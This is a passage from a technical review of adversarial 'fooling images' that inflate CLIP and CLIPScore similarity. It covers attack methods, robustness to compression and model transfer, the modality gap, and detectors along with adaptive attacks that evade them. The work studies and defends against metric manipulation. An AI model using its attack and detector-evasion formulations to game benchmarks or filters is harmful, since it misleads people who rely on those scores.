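A subtler method would raise every image's score by 0.63 points, or 0.0063 in raw cosine. In the earlier example of a signed gradient step, changing each pixel value by one level out of 255 raised the cosine by about 0.04, more than six times what is needed. No image would have a suspicious score or look visibly different.

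Real improvements on benchmarks are similar in size. *ADT* (2025), a method for fine-tuning image generators, raised the average CLIP score over 5,000 prompts by 0.002 to 0.009 across five set-ups, whose starting scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.37. A manipulation this small could pass for ordinary progress and still change a ranking.

### How much the score moves without an attack

A rise in score is evidence of an attack only if it exceeds the changes that happen without one. Zhang and Wan's one-level test, which brightens a picture too slightly to see, measures this noise for single images. It shifted the raw cosine by 0.0074 on average and by 0.073 at most. The white-canvas attack raised the cosine by 0.155, about twice the largest shift, so noise of this kind does not explain the rise. A rise of 0.01 in a single image would be very weak evidence of an attack because it is close to the average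 shift.

The floor for a benchmark average is lower. Zhang and Wan averaged the absolute size of each shift, so a rise of 2 points and a fall of 2 points count as an average shift of 2, although together they leave the benchmark average unchanged. If the shifts went up and down at random and followed a bell curve, an average over 1,000 images would typically move by only about 0.03 points. If they all went the same way, it would move by the full 0.74 points of the average shift. The second case could happen because the test brightens every picture. The published figures do not show where the actual movement falls between these limits, but the signed mean of the same 1,000 shifts would show it.

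Zhang and Wan ran each generator with three random seeds, which are numbers that set the random noise an image is generated from. No generator's average moved by more than 0.18 points between seeds, but the ranking still changed. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored below PixArt-Sigma with two of the seeds and 0.01 points above it with the third. A claimed attack on a benchmark should therefore move the average by clearly more than 0.2 points with this number of prompts.

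Even a small gap in scores can be statistically significant. In the same study, a gap of 0.15 points between two generators passed the usual test at the 5% level. Zhang and Wan recommend also reporting how often one generator's image beats the other's for the same prompt. On a manipulated benchmark, this would expose the attack on 19 images, because that attack improves the score on only 1.9% of the prompts.

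### Does the image still contradict the text?

None of these measures distinguishes a fooling image from a good picture of the target. The tester also has to confirm that the image does not show what the prompt describes, which is separate from judging whether it looks good.

The main studies of fooling images rely on the researchers' own visual judgment. Freiberger and colleagues invite readers to judge how prominent the artefacts in the PGD images are. Chen and colleagues judged the mismatch between image and text by eye. Gupta and colleagues did the same, though few people would disagree that their white square with scattered dots does not show a spaniel.

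Inspection is often enough when the attacker changes a photograph only slightly. If the original shows a harbour and no pixel value has changed by more than 2 out of 255, the result still shows a harbour, so the tester only has to check that the original did not match the prompt. In one of their ImageNet experiments, Chen and colleagues optimised 50 photographs from each of 25 classes, using each photograph's own class as the target prompt, so the originals already matched. The scores rose, but a photograph of a dog optimised for "dog" still shows a dog, so these are not fooling images under the paper's own definition.

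Where the search is free to change the picture, the authors' own inspection is weaker evidence because they know the target and want the attack to work. The portrait of Newton that turned into Einstein shows how far a picture can drift towards its prompt. Ratings by people who do not know the purpose of the test would be more convincing. In a simple version, each rater sees a picture and says whether it shows what the text describes. Matching and unrelated images are mixed in to catch raters who always give the same answer. The number of pictures matters even if the result is unanimous. If raters reject all 50 fooling images in a sample, the share of all such images that people would accept could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

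A second model is cheaper than human raters, but it has to be independent of CLIP. Gupta and colleagues suggest captioning models as a safeguard, though they did not test one. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues used four models to caption pictures that carried an attack pattern, then measured how far the captions overlapped with the attacker's target text. On photographs from MS COCO, the overlap was between 11 and 18 on BLEU-4, a 100-point scale that counts shared sequences of up to four words. The attack therefore influenced the captions, but the overlap doesn't measure what the pictures show, because all four models use image encoders trained like CLIP's.

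Checking an image with a second model, such as a captioner, is informative mainly when the result conflicts with CLIPScore. If an image scores high for "the Mona Lisa" but the caption describes a harbour, the image probably shows a harbour. If the caption also names the Mona Lisa, either the image shows the painting or the attack has fooled both models.

Other automatic scores vary too much to settle close cases. Zhang and Wan ran their one-level test on VQAScore, which uses a question-answering model to check whether the picture matches the text, and on DSGScore, which breaks the text into several small questions. VQAScore changed by 0.44 points on average and 10.36 at most. DSGScore changed by 3.09 points on average and 50 at most, as would happen if one of two questions got a different answer.

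### Does the effect survive a copy, a crop or another model?

Search engines and training pipelines usually resize and recompress pictures, so a tester should score the image again after ordinary processing.

Gupta and colleagues did this for 64 of their dotted canvases, still ranking each against all 1,000 class labels:

| Processing | Mean cosine | Intended label first | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
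| None | 0.336 | 93.8% | 1 |
| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 0.230 | 14.1% | 23 |
| Slight blur | 0.219 | 18.8% | 21 |
| Shrinking to half size and back | 0.215 | 14.1% | 21 |
| Cropping to the central 90% | 0.202 | 4.7% | 119 |

After compression, the target label ranked first for nine of the 64 images (14.1%), down from 60. The cosine kept about a third of its rise over the blank canvas, leaving it well below the 0.267 of real photographs. For full captions as targets, the top-1 rate fell from 82.8% to 3.1%. An attacker whose image is compressed on upload would fail most of the time with this method. But the 14.1% rate for labels is still 141 times chance, so compression does not erase the signal completely.

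Freiberger and colleagues' images are also fragile. When the team blurred one square patch at a time, each covering about 5% of the picture, the cosine similarity fell by 0.1 to 0.2 wherever the patch was, and by less for the real paintings. A fall of 0.2 would lower the PGD image's score from 0.46 to 0.26, below most of the paintings it had outscored.

An attacker can prepare for image processing by applying random versions of it while searching for an adversarial image. Zhang and colleagues did this with compression, blur, colour changes and several geometric changes. Their hubs still came first for 24.6% of queries against a system that applied such changes. This is far below 85.1%, but it is still a serious problem for a search engine if one picture comes first in a quarter of all searches. So when processing defeats an attack that was not designed to survive it, that is weak evidence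 that processing will stop other attacks.

Scoring the images with a different model is a harder test. Across all 1,000 targets, the dotted canvases made on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16 ranked the intended label first 93.9% of the time on that model, but only 1.1% of the time on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. The label's median rank on ViT-B/32 was 176, better than the 500 or so expected by chance, so a little of the effect carries over. Canvases made on ViT-B/32 and scored by ViT-B/16 had a success rate of 0.4%.

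The hubs transferred much better to some models than to others. Zhang and colleagues optimised each hub on three models and tested it on a fourth. It came first for about 76% of queries on ImageBind and on an OpenCLIP transformer, but for at most 0.2% on AudioCLIP and an OpenCLIP ResNet. The two high results are weaker evidence of transfer than they seem, because ImageBind keeps the core image encoder of that OpenCLIP transformer, and the hubs tested on either model were optimised partly on the other.

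Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence of transfer. They search for a single pattern δ that an attacker can add to any picture, changing each pixel value by at most 12 out of 255. The targeted version solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\bigl[\cos\bigl(\mathbf{g}(x+\delta),\,\mathbf{f}(c)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where the average runs over many photographs $x$, and $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{f}$ are the image and text encoders. The largest search draws on 64 public models related to CLIP. At each step it picks 16 of them, favouring those that the pattern has fooled least or that it has seldom tried, and moves the pattern in the direction that raises their average score. This should stop the pattern from relying on the quirks of one model.

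The team tested patterns for ten target texts on nine models that were not used in the search, including the ViT-B/32 that CLIPScore uses. They added the target text to the class labels of eight image collections and checked whether it became the best match. It did for 80.4% of the pictures on average. The rate was 100% on a collection with ten classes and 57.2% on ImageNet, which has 1,000, so the average is high partly because some collections had few competing labels. The 57.2% on unseen models is still far above the 1.1% for the dotted canvases.

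The same patterns did less well as an attack on image search. When the target text was the query, the altered picture had an average rank of 167.5 among 3,900, which is in the top 5% but too low for most users ever to see. Huang and colleagues report success rates and ranks for these targeted attacks but not the cosines, so their results do not show whether the altered pictures would outscore true images on CLIPScore.

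In that paper's main results, "attack success rate" means the proportion of a model's accuracy that the attack destroys. The patterns in those experiments push an image's vector away from its original position without aiming at any text, so a rate of 75.6% is not evidence that an attacker raised the score for a chosen text.

### A scorecard for one attack

The white-canvas attack of Gupta and colleagues has the most complete published results, enough to fill most of a scorecard. The figures are for ImageNet labels and OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, with 1,000 targets unless the table lists another number.

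| Measure | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.331 | Blank canvas: 0.176 |
| Rise | 0.155 | One-level pixel test: 0.007 on average, 0.073 at most |
| Margin over true photographs | 0.065 | True photographs: 0.267 |
| Share of true photographs outscored | Not reported | |
| Mean and median rank among 1,000 texts | 2.1 and 1 | Chance: 500.5 |
| Intended text first | 94.1% | Random dots: 0.1% |
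| Intended text in the top five | 98.5% | Random dots: 0.5% |
| Rank among pictures | Not reported | |
| Conflict between image and text | Judged by the authors | White canvas with coloured dots |
| First after JPEG compression (64 targets) | 14.1% | Before compression: 93.8% |
| First on a sibling model | 1.1% | On the original model: 93.9% |

This is clearly a successful attack on labelling if the system scores the original file with the same model. A filter with a threshold of 0.28 would accept a typical dotted canvas, but if it recompressed images first, it would reject most of the canvases because their mean score would fall to 0.23. The margin of 0.065 over true photographs is less secure than the rise in score, because it is smaller than the largest shift in Zhang and Wan's test. However, that test used a different set-up, and an average over 1,000 targets varies much less than the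 score of a single image.

The scorecard does not show whether the canvases would rank first in an image search, because a large collection contains many photographs that score well above the average of 0.267. Also reporting the share of real photographs that each canvas outscores would help. This would take little extra work, since Gupta and colleagues had already scored the real photographs of each class to get their average and would only need to count how many scored below the canvas.

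## Why a high score can come apart from what the picture shows

A white square with a few hundred coloured dots can outscore real photographs of a spaniel for the text "a photo of an Irish water spaniel". Researchers have offered three explanations, which could all be true. One is the modality gap, which means that CLIP places real pictures at some distance from their own captions, so other images can get closer. Another is that the image encoder gives meaningful positions to pictures unlike any photograph, when ideally they would match no text. The third is that neural networks in general respond strongly to many small input changes that push the output in the same direction.

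### The room above a true match

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name and a way to measure it. They took 5,000 captioned photographs, averaged the image vectors and the text vectors separately (all rescaled to length 1), and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\boldsymbol{\Delta} = \bar{\mathbf{g}} - \bar{\mathbf{f}}.$$

For CLIP, this gap vector has a length of 0.82. Freiberger and colleagues, who based their attack on this gap, argue that it limits the match between a real picture and its caption to about 0.3, but doesn't limit other images. A search among those images might then find one closer to the text than any true match.

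The gap is only part of the reason why true matches score so low. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2(1 − cos), so a pair with a cosine of 0.3 has a squared distance of 1.4. Averaged over many pairs, this splits into the offset that all pairs share and the mismatch particular to each pair:

$$\underbrace{1.40}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.82^2}_{\text{shared offset: } 0.67} + \underbrace{0.73}_{\text{pair by pair}}$$

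The shared offset accounts for slightly less than half of the difference between pictures and captions. If it were the only difference, true pairs would score about 0.66.

An altered image can also cross the gap between image and text vectors. In the attacks on ImageBind described earlier, photographs changed by at most 4 out of 255 reached a cosine of 0.87 with a random label. For comparison, Liang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.51 between two captions. *Unaligning Everything* (Salman, Shams and Liu, 2024) reports a 100% success rate at matching an image to the vector of a chosen text through unnoticeable changes. So the encoder can map an image to the region where text vectors lie, although it does not map ordinary photographs there.

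### Why training leaves a gap

Liang and colleagues traced the gap to two causes, the encoders' random starting weights and contrastive training. A network with random weights already produces vectors that lie in a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two image vectors is 0.99. Two encoders start with different cones, so there is a gap before training begins. Training a model from the usual starting point widened the gap from 1.19 to 1.30. When the team reduced the gap to 0.04 before training, it grew back to 0.75. Training therefore creates a gap by itself, and the usual starting point makes it wider.

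Later papers disagree about which part of training causes the gap between image and text vectors. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) attribute it to the captions in *Two Effects, One Trigger*. A caption usually names the main object and omits most other details, so the image encoder cannot predict which details the caption will mention. They tested this with pictures of digits that varied in colour, size and thickness, and with captions that mentioned more or fewer of these properties. The gap shrank as the captions became more complete. With complete captions, training closed the gap even when it was wide at the start.

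In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) attribute the gap to the loss function. They trained two image encoders, without any text, from identical starting weights, and gave each a differently distorted copy of the same handwritten digit. The two sets of vectors ended up 0.75 apart when the loss multiplied every cosine by 100, as CLIP's does, but only 0.07 apart when the factor was about 11.

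Their analysis starts with the pairs that the model cannot rank correctly. If a wrong partner's cosine is 0.05 higher than the right one's, the factor of 100 turns that difference into a loss of about 5. Shrinking the spread of all the cosines to a fifth leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts that loss to roughly 1. But when an image has nearly the same cosine with every text, the texts form a tight cluster some distance from the image, which is the modality gap.

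Two other papers also link the gap to the training procedure. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) found that the gap persisted in an idealised set-up that excluded the causes suspected in earlier work. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, training first flattens both clusters along the direction that separates them. The loss then has no slope in that direction, so the separation stays.

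The caption explanation and the loss explanation may be compatible. In the distorted digits of Mager and colleagues, too, some details reach only one encoder, which is one source of unavoidable ranking errors. Incomplete captions could cause such errors in CLIP, and the loss could turn them into a modality gap. No experiment has confirmed this combination, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that most earlier explanations rest on numerical examples with few data pairs.

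### Moving the vectors closer together

Freiberger and colleagues tested the gap explanation with a method from Liang and colleagues. They shifted every image vector and every text vector towards the other group:

$$\mathbf{g}' = \hat{\mathbf{g}} - \lambda\boldsymbol{\Delta}, \qquad \mathbf{f}' = \hat{\mathbf{f}} + \lambda\boldsymbol{\Delta}.$$

With a weight λ of 0.25, each group moves a quarter of the way toward the other, so the gap between their averages halves. They chose this weight to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. They then used the shifted model to rescore their fooling images for 25 ImageNet classes, and made new images to fool it. The table gives the share of true images that the fooling images outscored.

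| Method | Made on the original, scored on the original | Made on the original, scored after the shift | Made after the shift, scored after the shift | Made after the shift, scored on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free descent | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% | 76.64% |
| CMA-ES with a decoder | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% | 48.56% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% | 52.88% |

A little algebra shows why the existing images fail. For a fixed text, the dot product after the shift is

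$$\mathbf{g}'\cdot\mathbf{f}' = \hat{\mathbf{g}}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{f}} + \lambda\,\hat{\mathbf{g}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\Delta} + \text{a constant},$$

where the constant is the same for every image. The middle term is a bonus for image vectors that lie on the photographs' side of the gap. Real photographs all get a similar bonus, because their vectors vary little along the gap, so their order hardly changes. A fooling image whose vector has moved towards the texts gets a smaller bonus or even a penalty.

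The averages published by Liang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of this effect. A photograph with a typical position along the gap and a cosine of 0.30 with its caption would rise to 0.49 after the shift. A fooling image at 0.45 would rise to 0.66 if its vector were still on the photographs' side of the gap. If its vector had moved three quarters of the way to the texts' side, it would stay at 0.45, below the photograph.

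The fall from 99.92% to 3.2% is good evidence that the existing images had moved a long way across the gap, but weaker evidence that the gap makes the attack possible. The shifted score penalises exactly this movement, and an attacker can optimise for the shifted score instead. The new free-descent image still outscored 790 of the 1,250 real photographs. The remaining half of the gap may explain that success, or the attack may not depend on the gap. The experiment used only one weight and one image per method, which is too little to tell which explanation is right.

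As a defence, the shift needs only one addition per vector and no retraining, and it stops images that an attacker made for the ordinary score. It protects much less against an attacker who knows about it. Reports of its side effects conflict. Chowers and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy when they moved the text vectors along a direction in which they do not vary, and the model's answers became more stable under random noise, rounding and rephrased text. They did not test optimised attacks. Schrodi and colleagues closed the gap by instead deleting the few vector components that contribute most to it, and performance fell.

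### Pictures unlike any photograph

CLIP is trained on photographs and other pictures from the web, and this training does not determine what vectors other kinds of input should get. The encoder still gives every input a vector, and if the input is unlike the training data, that vector may point towards a text for no reason that a person would recognise.

Freiberger and colleagues compared the vectors of a photograph and a PGD-altered version that still resembled it, and found a cosine of just 0.29, or an angle of 73°. Two unrelated photographs are usually closer than that, since Liang and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.47 for a CLIP image encoder. The attack also seems to have turned the vector much further than a high score requires. The mean vector of the ten painting titles has a length of about 0.66 or more, so a turn of about 34° or less would be enough to raise the average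 cosine from 0.12 to 0.46.

Freiberger and colleagues conclude that the altered picture lies off the natural-image manifold, the region where the vectors of real pictures lie. The cosine alone does not prove this, because some pairs of real photographs have a cosine as low as 0.05, so a vector can be far from one photograph and close to others. Comparing the altered picture with its nearest neighbours in a large collection would be a better test. The team also notes that its attack needed a large perturbation budget, but this is much weaker evidence now that attacks on a single label succeed with far smaller budgets.

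Gupta and colleagues looked at what lies between a fooling image and a real one. They blended each dotted canvas with a photograph of its target, pixel by pixel:

$$x(a) = (1-a)\,x_{\text{fool}} + a\,x_{\text{photo}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

The dots and the photograph both score well, but the score often dropped sharply as soon as the photograph began to mix in, and recovered only when the blend was almost all photograph. This happened for both class labels and full captions. If the dots were a faint version of the photograph, the score should have stayed high throughout. Gupta and colleagues infer that the photograph scores well because of its visible content, while the dots score well because of a pattern that only the encoder responds to.

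The drop rules out the idea that the dots are a degraded picture of a spaniel. It is uncertain what else the drop shows, because even mild compression destroys most of the dots' effect. A blend of two real photographs might also score lower, since it is not a natural picture either. Blending pairs of real photographs of the same class would show how much of the drop comes from the blending itself.

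### An encoder without text

The clearest evidence that the modality gap cannot be the only cause comes from DINOv3, an image encoder trained only on images. It has no text encoder, so there is no gap between images and texts to exploit. Gupta and colleagues gave each ImageNet class a target vector by averaging the vectors of its 50 validation photographs, then ran the white-canvas attack as before.

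| | White canvas | Dotted canvas | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with the class average | −0.036 | 0.537 | 0.580 |
| Median cosine with the class average | −0.034 | 0.637 | 0.610 |

Changing about 0.6% of the pixel channels made the intended class rank first among 1,000 for 85.8% of the canvases and in the top five for 94.9%. With the same number of random dots, the intended class ranked first 0.1% of the time, as chance would predict. The attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on a smaller version of DINOv3 and 72.5% of the time on a larger one. The median canvas scored higher than the median photograph, but the canvases' mean score was lower because some attacks failed badly.

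True matches score well below 1 in DINOv3, as they do in CLIP. A single photograph of a spaniel differs from the average of 50 spaniels, which leaves room for another image to score higher. The modality gap is one reason true matches score below the maximum, and comparing an individual picture with a general target can be another.

Canvases made using one encoder rarely work on the other. DINOv3 ranked the intended class first for 0.6% of the canvases made using CLIP, and CLIP did so for 0.2% of those made using DINOv3. If the dots contained a hidden likeness of the target, both encoders should have responded to it. The effect of the dots apparently depends on quirks of the encoder used to make them.

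### Many small changes

An attack on a photograph can also succeed because tiny changes to its pixel values add up, as the estimate for a single gradient step showed. This weakness does not depend on text either, since image classifiers and measures that compare two pictures, such as DreamSim, have it too.

Different parts of the adversarial pattern probably also depend on one another, so their effects do not simply add up. When Freiberger and colleagues blurred a patch covering 5% of a fooling image, its cosine fell by 0.1 to 0.2. The whole attack had raised the cosine by roughly 0.4, so the loss should have been about 0.02 if every area contributed equally and independently. Blurring is a crude test because it adds a new flat patch to the picture, but the same blur affected real paintings less.

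The dotted canvases fit this explanation worst, because they contain a few hundred large changes instead of many small ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Observation | Modality gap | Inputs unlike photographs | Many small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the gap defeats existing fooling images | Expected | Possible | Not expected |
| New images still outscore 39% to 63% of photographs | Partly explained | Expected | Expected |
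| Changes of 1 out of 255 raise a photograph's cosine to 0.57 | Explains only the room above true matches | Not expected | Expected |
| A few hundred dots on white beat photographs | Explains only the room above true matches | Expected | Not expected |
| The dots also work on DINOv3 | Cannot explain it | Expected | Not expected |

The gap helps explain why true matches in CLIP are easy to outscore, but not how an image outscores them. Explaining that requires at least one of the other two explanations, which are not sharply distinct. For example, a photograph with an optimised pattern of one-level changes looks ordinary to a person, but no camera would produce that pattern, so the photograph is also unlike the encoder's training data.

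A better test would run the same attack on encoders trained with and without a gap, and with and without training against small changes. Mager and colleagues have already produced a suitable model with little gap by changing the loss so that an image's wrong answers include a few other images as well as texts. With 1% of the examples mixed this way, fine-tuning left a gap of 0.12 instead of 0.88, and the right caption ranked first just as often, in about 76% of cases. Their published distances, read as squared distances, imply that true pairs then average about 0.58 instead of 0.31. The gap would be a minor factor if fooling images could outscore photographs just as easily on such a model, but it would matter more than the DINOv3 results suggest if they mostly failed.

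### Does CLIP rely too much on colour?

Chen and colleagues also suspect that CLIP learned to depend on colour and neglect shape and texture, because their fooling images lose most of their score when converted to greyscale. They did not test this, and one of their own results casts doubt on it. Ordinary photographs lost less than a tenth of their score in the same conversion. If CLIP depended heavily on colour, those scores should have dropped much more.

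A simpler possibility is that greyscale conversion damages the optimised pattern, as blurring and compression do. The attack sets the red, green and blue values separately, and the conversion replaces all three with a single brightness value. Running the attack with the three values forced to be equal would help to test this explanation. If the resulting grey images scored as highly as the coloured ones, the attack would not need colour to work.

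## Detecting a manipulated image

A FoCLIP image loses most of its score when converted to greyscale, and Chen and colleagues used this drop, whatever its cause, to detect manipulated images. Such a detector is meant to filter out fooling images before anyone relies on their scores, and it leaves CLIPScore itself unchanged.

### Scoring the image again in grey

The test scores the image against the target prompts, converts it to greyscale and scores it again. The average change is

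$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|s(x,c_i) - s(\text{Gray}(x),c_i)\bigr|,$$

and the test flags the image if all three of these conditions hold:

$$s(x) > \theta, \qquad D(x) > \tau_1, \qquad \frac{D(x)}{s(x)} > \tau_2.$$

The first condition requires a high score for the colour image, the second a large absolute change in score, and the third a large change relative to the colour score. Chen and colleagues report that optimised images lost 63.2% of their score on average, while the original photographs lost 8.5%. The example below applies those averages to two images, with made-up thresholds of θ = 0.25, τ₁ = 0.10 and τ₂ = 0.30.

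| | Fooling image | Genuine photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Score in colour | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Score in grey | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Absolute change | 0.38 | 0.026 |
| Relative change | 0.63 | 0.085 |
| Flagged? | Yes | No |

With these thresholds, the absolute condition (τ₁) rarely matters. An image that scores above 0.33 and loses more than 30% of its score also loses more than 0.10, so τ₁ affects only images that score between 0.25 and 0.33.

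The test requires the target prompts, which a training-data filter has because each image comes with a caption. A search engine receives the image before the query, so it could store two vectors for each image, one from the colour version and one from the greyscale version, and compare both with each query. It could also compare the two vectors with each other, without any text. The change in any prompt's score cannot exceed the distance between the two unit vectors, so a change of 0.38 means their cosine is at most 1 − 0.38²/2, or about 0.93.

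Prompts that mention colours are likely to cause false alarms. Converting a photograph of a red car to greyscale removes the red, so its score for "a red car" may fall sharply even if nobody has manipulated the photograph. The ImageNet labels in the paper's test mostly don't mention colours, so the test provides little evidence about this problem.

### What the 91% covers

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on the 1,250 ImageNet photographs they had optimised, each towards its own category, and used the untouched originals as the genuine images. Because the optimised photographs still match their text, the experiment tests whether the rule detects optimisation, but not whether it detects a picture that contradicts its caption.

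The thresholds are another weakness. Chen and colleagues adjusted τ₁ and τ₂ repeatedly after studying the score distributions, and they mention no separate images for this tuning. If they tuned and tested the method on the same images, the 91% is somewhat too high, though probably not by much, because a rule with so few thresholds cannot adapt much to 2,500 images. A bigger worry is that thresholds chosen for one attack may not suit another. Chen and colleagues themselves say it is hard to show that the method works generally, especially when manipulated and original images have similar scores.

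If an image scores 0.60 when true matches score about 0.3, a defender could flag it on that score alone, without converting it to greyscale. The paper does not compare its greyscale test with this simpler rule, so it is unclear how much the greyscale score adds.

The paper also calls the 91% "accuracy" in one place and "precision" in another. Accuracy is the share of all images that the test classifies correctly, and precision is the share of flagged images that are manipulated. If a test catches half of the manipulated images and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones, then with equal numbers of both, its precision is 0.50/0.55, or 91%, but its accuracy is 72.5%.

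### A classifier trained on manipulated images

Freiberger and colleagues trained a network to recognise the visible artefacts that their PGD attack leaves. The network does not need the target prompts. They started from VGG19, an older image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further on 60,000 images. Half were ordinary photographs, and the other half were photographs they had altered with 100 PGD steps against ViT-B/32, the CLIP model behind CLIPScore, to match 25 randomly chosen classes.

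After one pass through the training images, the detector correctly classified 99.01% of 10,000 new images, making 99 mistakes. This result is more reliable than the greyscale test's 91% because the team used separate images for training, validation and testing.

But the manipulated test images came from the same attack as the training images. The paper gives no detection rates for free descent, for the black-box search or for PGD with a smaller cap. The very small changes that are enough to raise the score for a single prompt leave much fainter artefacts, and a network trained on stronger artefacts might miss them.

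### When manipulated images are rare

In both experiments, half the images were manipulated. In a large web collection the share would presumably be far smaller. Suppose it is one in 10,000, so that a million images include 100 manipulated and 999,900 genuine ones. Suppose also that the greyscale test misclassifies 9% of each group and VGG19 misclassifies 0.99% of each.

| | Greyscale test | VGG19 detector |
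|---|---|---|
| Manipulated images caught | 91 | 99 |
| Genuine images flagged | 89,991 | 9,899 |
| Share of flagged images that are manipulated | 0.10% | 0.99% |

Someone who checked the flagged images by hand would find one manipulated image in about 990 with the greyscale test and one in about 100 with VGG19. The greyscale figure is the same whether the 91% is accuracy or precision. A precision of 91% on equal numbers of manipulated and genuine images means that the test flags manipulated images about ten times as often as genuine ones, and so does an accuracy of 91% with equal error rates.

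For half of the images it flags to be manipulated, the VGG19 detector must wrongly flag no more than about one genuine image in 10,000. A test with 5,000 genuine photographs is too small to establish a rate that low. Even if the detector flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as six in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

The harm from false positives depends on what happens to the flagged images. A team filtering training data would lose little by discarding 1% of its genuine images, and would remove nearly all of the manipulated ones if they came from the attack the detector was designed to detect. But a website that blocked flagged uploads or accused users of tampering would be wrong about 99% of the time.

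### Detectors that use CLIP's own vectors

More recent detectors look for irregularities in the output of CLIP or a related model. Papers on these detectors usually report the AUC, which is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Unlike precision, the AUC does not depend on how rare manipulated images are.

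*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that an attack moves an image's vector away from the region where real pictures lie. One version of the detector averages the distances from the image's vector to its ten nearest neighbours in a batch of real pictures. Another estimates the local intrinsic dimensionality, which measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The detector needs no target prompt, and both versions came close to an AUC of 100 on CLIP when the attack was not designed to evade them.

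Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, score each image against 70 general prompts on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. They condense the scores into 43 numbers, which a small network uses to classify the image as manipulated or not. Some of the numbers measure how similar the scores are for related prompts, and others measure how much CLIP's output changes when the image is very slightly shifted, blurred or adjusted in contrast, much as the greyscale test measures the effect of removing colour.

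These stability measurements were the most useful addition. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the basic statistics for each subject detected 74.1% of the manipulated images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Adding the stability measurements raised this to 88.3%, and using the full set of numbers raised it to 92.9%. This requires four passes through the image encoder instead of one. A 5% false-alarm rate would also mean wrongly flagging about 50,000 images in the collection of a million.

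Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, test for tampering by using CLIP to compare an image with ten texts, such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They combine the ten cosines into one score, using 200 clean images to set the weights. Small changes in wording can matter a lot, since "An image with noise" worked well but "A noisy image" was useless. On attacks against one classifier, the AUC was above 99 for PGD and similar methods, but about 78 for two attacks whose changes follow the edges in the picture.

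The attacks in that study targeted classifiers other than CLIP. The three images that Freiberger and colleagues made for the painting titles all scored higher for "Random noise image" than any real painting did, which is a small hint that the idea could work for fooling images too. However, the attacks that produced these images were not designed to keep that score low.

### Attackers who know about the detector

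An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must defeat. If $d(x)$ is the detector's suspicion score, the attacker can search for

$$\max_x\; s(x) - \mu\, d(x),$$

where μ sets how much weight to give to avoiding detection. When the detector is a neural network such as VGG19, backpropagation gives the slope of $d$ for every pixel value, just as it does for CLIPScore. The ten cosines of Krakover and colleagues are even easier to include, since they are the same kind of quantity that the attacker is already optimising. Their paper reports no test of this kind.

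The table shows how the other two CLIP detectors performed when the attack took them into account. All figures are AUCs for a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

| Detector | Images | Attack ignores the detector | Attack includes the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to neighbours (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues) | Flickr30k | 100 | 61.2 |
| Distance to neighbours (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues) | MS COCO | 100 | 68.4 |
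| Local dimensionality (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues) | Flickr30k | 99.4 | 31.6 |
| Local dimensionality (Hasanebrahimi and colleagues) | MS COCO | 99.98 | 83.8 |
| Response profiles (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | CIFAR-10 | 98.9 | 82.4 |
| Response profiles (Vashagh and Razavi-Far) | STL-10 | 98.0 | 86.0 |

An AUC of 61 is hard to reconcile with Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' claim that their detector is robust to adaptive attacks. An AUC of 31.6 is worse than guessing, because it means the detector usually rates the genuine image as more suspicious than the manipulated one. Their attacker did not even know which real pictures the detector would use for comparison. The response profiles were more robust, though the two figures in each of those rows come from separate experiments.

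These attacks pushed an image's vector away from its original position or changed the image's predicted label. None was designed to raise the score for a chosen text, so the results don't show how well either detector would catch images made to fool CLIPScore, with or without an adaptive attacker.

CLIP can be retrained to recognise fooling images, but an attacker can then make new ones against the retrained model. Freiberger and colleagues trained CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a special "off-manifold" label instead of a real class. The original fooling image then scored well below real photographs, but a new one made against the retrained model scored about as high as the average real photograph.

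Detectors for ordinary image classifiers have failed in this way for years. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detection methods with adaptive attacks. Researchers proposing later defences often tried adaptive attacks on them first, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and the paper concludes that an attack must be tuned by hand to each defence.

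Researchers now largely agree on what a credible test of a detector requires. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, a variety of methods and a check that each search has converged. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, add that testers should confirm that the images stay within the perturbation budget and report how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise, a detector may look good only because the attack was weak. In *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts detectors from one classifier to another, all four attacks in the final evaluation take the detector into account.

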